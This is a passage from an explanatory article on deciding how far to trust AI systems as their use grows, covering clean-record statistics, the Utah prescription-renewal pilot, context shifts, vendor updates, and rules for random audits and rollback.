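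It isn't plausible to be 90% sure that a large language model has no faults, so the flat prior is closer to Utah's situation. A user in that position should assume that failures will happen and ask how many would be tolerable. By the rule of three, if the next stage is as large as the clean record, it could produce roughly three failures, whether that record is 20 uses or 20,000, and a stage ten times as large could produce about 30.

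By this rule, Utah's second phase is a fairly large step. It has four times as many patients as the first, so even after a first phase with no errors, it could involve about 12. Doctors would review those renewals after the pharmacy had received them, which limits how long a patient takes the wrong drug but may not prevent the first dose. Going from 1,250 patients to 20,000 in phase three could involve 48 errors, and doctors would never look at most of them. Whether this is acceptable depends mostly on the drug. An unnecessary month of allergy tablets does little harm, but a blood thinner could kill someone with a bleeding ulcer.

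### When the work or the system changes

Bootstrapping assumes that the wider use involves the same kind of work. If the work changes, only part of the old record still counts as evidence. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much of the record still counts for a self-driving car that has driven safely through one winter and will now be driven in summer.

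In one example, 14% of winter driving situations are dangerous, compared with 9% in summer, so the assessor is 90% confident that the car will fail no more often in summer than in winter. The assessor is also 80% confident that the car fails in at most one situation in 10,000 in either season. The assessor wants to show that it fails in at most one in 1,000 in summer. Under the most cautious assumptions that fit these beliefs, 1,000 winter situations without a failure replace only about 120 in summer.

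With 200 clean situations in summer, confidence in the claim is 84.4% without any winter record and 89.9% with 1,000 clean winter situations. More winter driving adds little after that, because it can't remove the 10% doubt about whether summer is really no worse. The exchange rate depends on the assessor's starting beliefs, so 12% isn't a general rule. In this example, the same car moved to easier conditions. A firm that moves its agent from domestic to foreign invoices, or a company that adds injectable drugs to its list, may face harder conditions and should expect less of its record to carry over.

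Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the software itself for later work. Such changes may be the greater problem for AI products, because companies update these products often. Doctronic's proposal to the state includes using clinical outcomes to further train the AI. A Doctronic founder also told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors found many of the AI's referrals too cautious.

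That would change what the 91% means. Suppose the company loosens the system to approve half of the 28 requests in 100 that it now refers to a doctor. If the system can't tell which referrals were unnecessary, doctors would object to about 10 of the 14 extra renewals, and their agreement with its recommendations would fall from 91% to about 81%. A well-designed update might do much better, but the phase one results can't show that. Mello calls the wider danger "scope creep", according to TechTarget. After a buyer has accepted a system, the vendor can change it substantially with much less scrutiny than the system faced at the start.

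Good records make an update easier to judge. Salako and Muhammad show that assessors need to know the type of each failure as well as the total. A car's safety monitor can brake for no reason or fail to brake in an emergency, and an assessor who knows only the total can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion, even when trying to be cautious. They describe logs that record the software version, the conditions and the kind of error for each decision. The firm can use such a log to separate the agent's results before an update from those after it, and missed faults from false alarms.

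### When to stop, retest and keep checking

A step-by-step plan needs to allow for reducing or ending reliance as well as extending it, because ending a pilot is much easier than ending a service that people have come to depend on. Nebraska Medicine, an American health system, dropped an AI tool for its cancer registry after the tool's accuracy levelled off near 80%, as Bruce (2026) reports in *The pilot we killed*. If a person checks every record and redoes the one in five that is wrong, such a tool still saves time as long as checking a record takes less than 80% of the time needed to write one from scratch. But the checker has to find every wrong record, and a health system can reasonably decide that the saving isn't worth it.

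The bookkeeper should write the rule for going back a step before taking the next one:

1. Check 50 randomly chosen invoices a month. If four or more verdicts are wrong, return to reviewing every invoice. An agent with a 2% error rate would trigger this by bad luck in about 2% of months, while one with a 10% error rate would trigger it in about 75%.
2. Stop at once after any single failure of a kind the firm can't afford, such as approving a changed bank account, whatever the overall error rate.
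3. Treat the end of each step as a decision. If nobody has looked at the results, the agent stays where it is.

After an update, the bookkeeper should run the old and new versions on the same saved invoices and compare the results invoice by invoice. Both versions can score 95 out of 100 even if the new one fixes five old mistakes and makes five new ones. The saved set should also include some fresh invoices, in case the vendor has adjusted the agent to the old ones. If the verdicts hardly change, a few weeks of full review may be enough before the firm returns to sampling, but the count of clean results for the new version still restarts from zero. Some vendors update their products without announcing it, so it is worth rerunning a few saved invoices every week.

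Random checks should continue after everyone trusts the agent, because that is about when people stop noticing mistakes. The checker should decide before seeing the agent's verdict, as the Ugandan health workers did. The checks must include cases the agent approved without help, since otherwise no one may ever notice a wrong approval. The sample must also be large enough to catch rare mistakes. If 20 of 20,000 renewals were wrong, a 5% random sample would miss all of them about 36% of the time, and a 10% sample about 12% of the time.

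A user with limited time can check a larger share of the cases where mistakes would be worse. Suppose Utah's doctors could review 500 of every 10,000 renewals, and patients asked for each of the original 192 drugs equally often. A random 5% sample would include about 13 of the 260 renewals for blood thinners and similar medicines. The doctors could instead review all 260 of those renewals before any reach a pharmacy, and check 240 of the rest at random.
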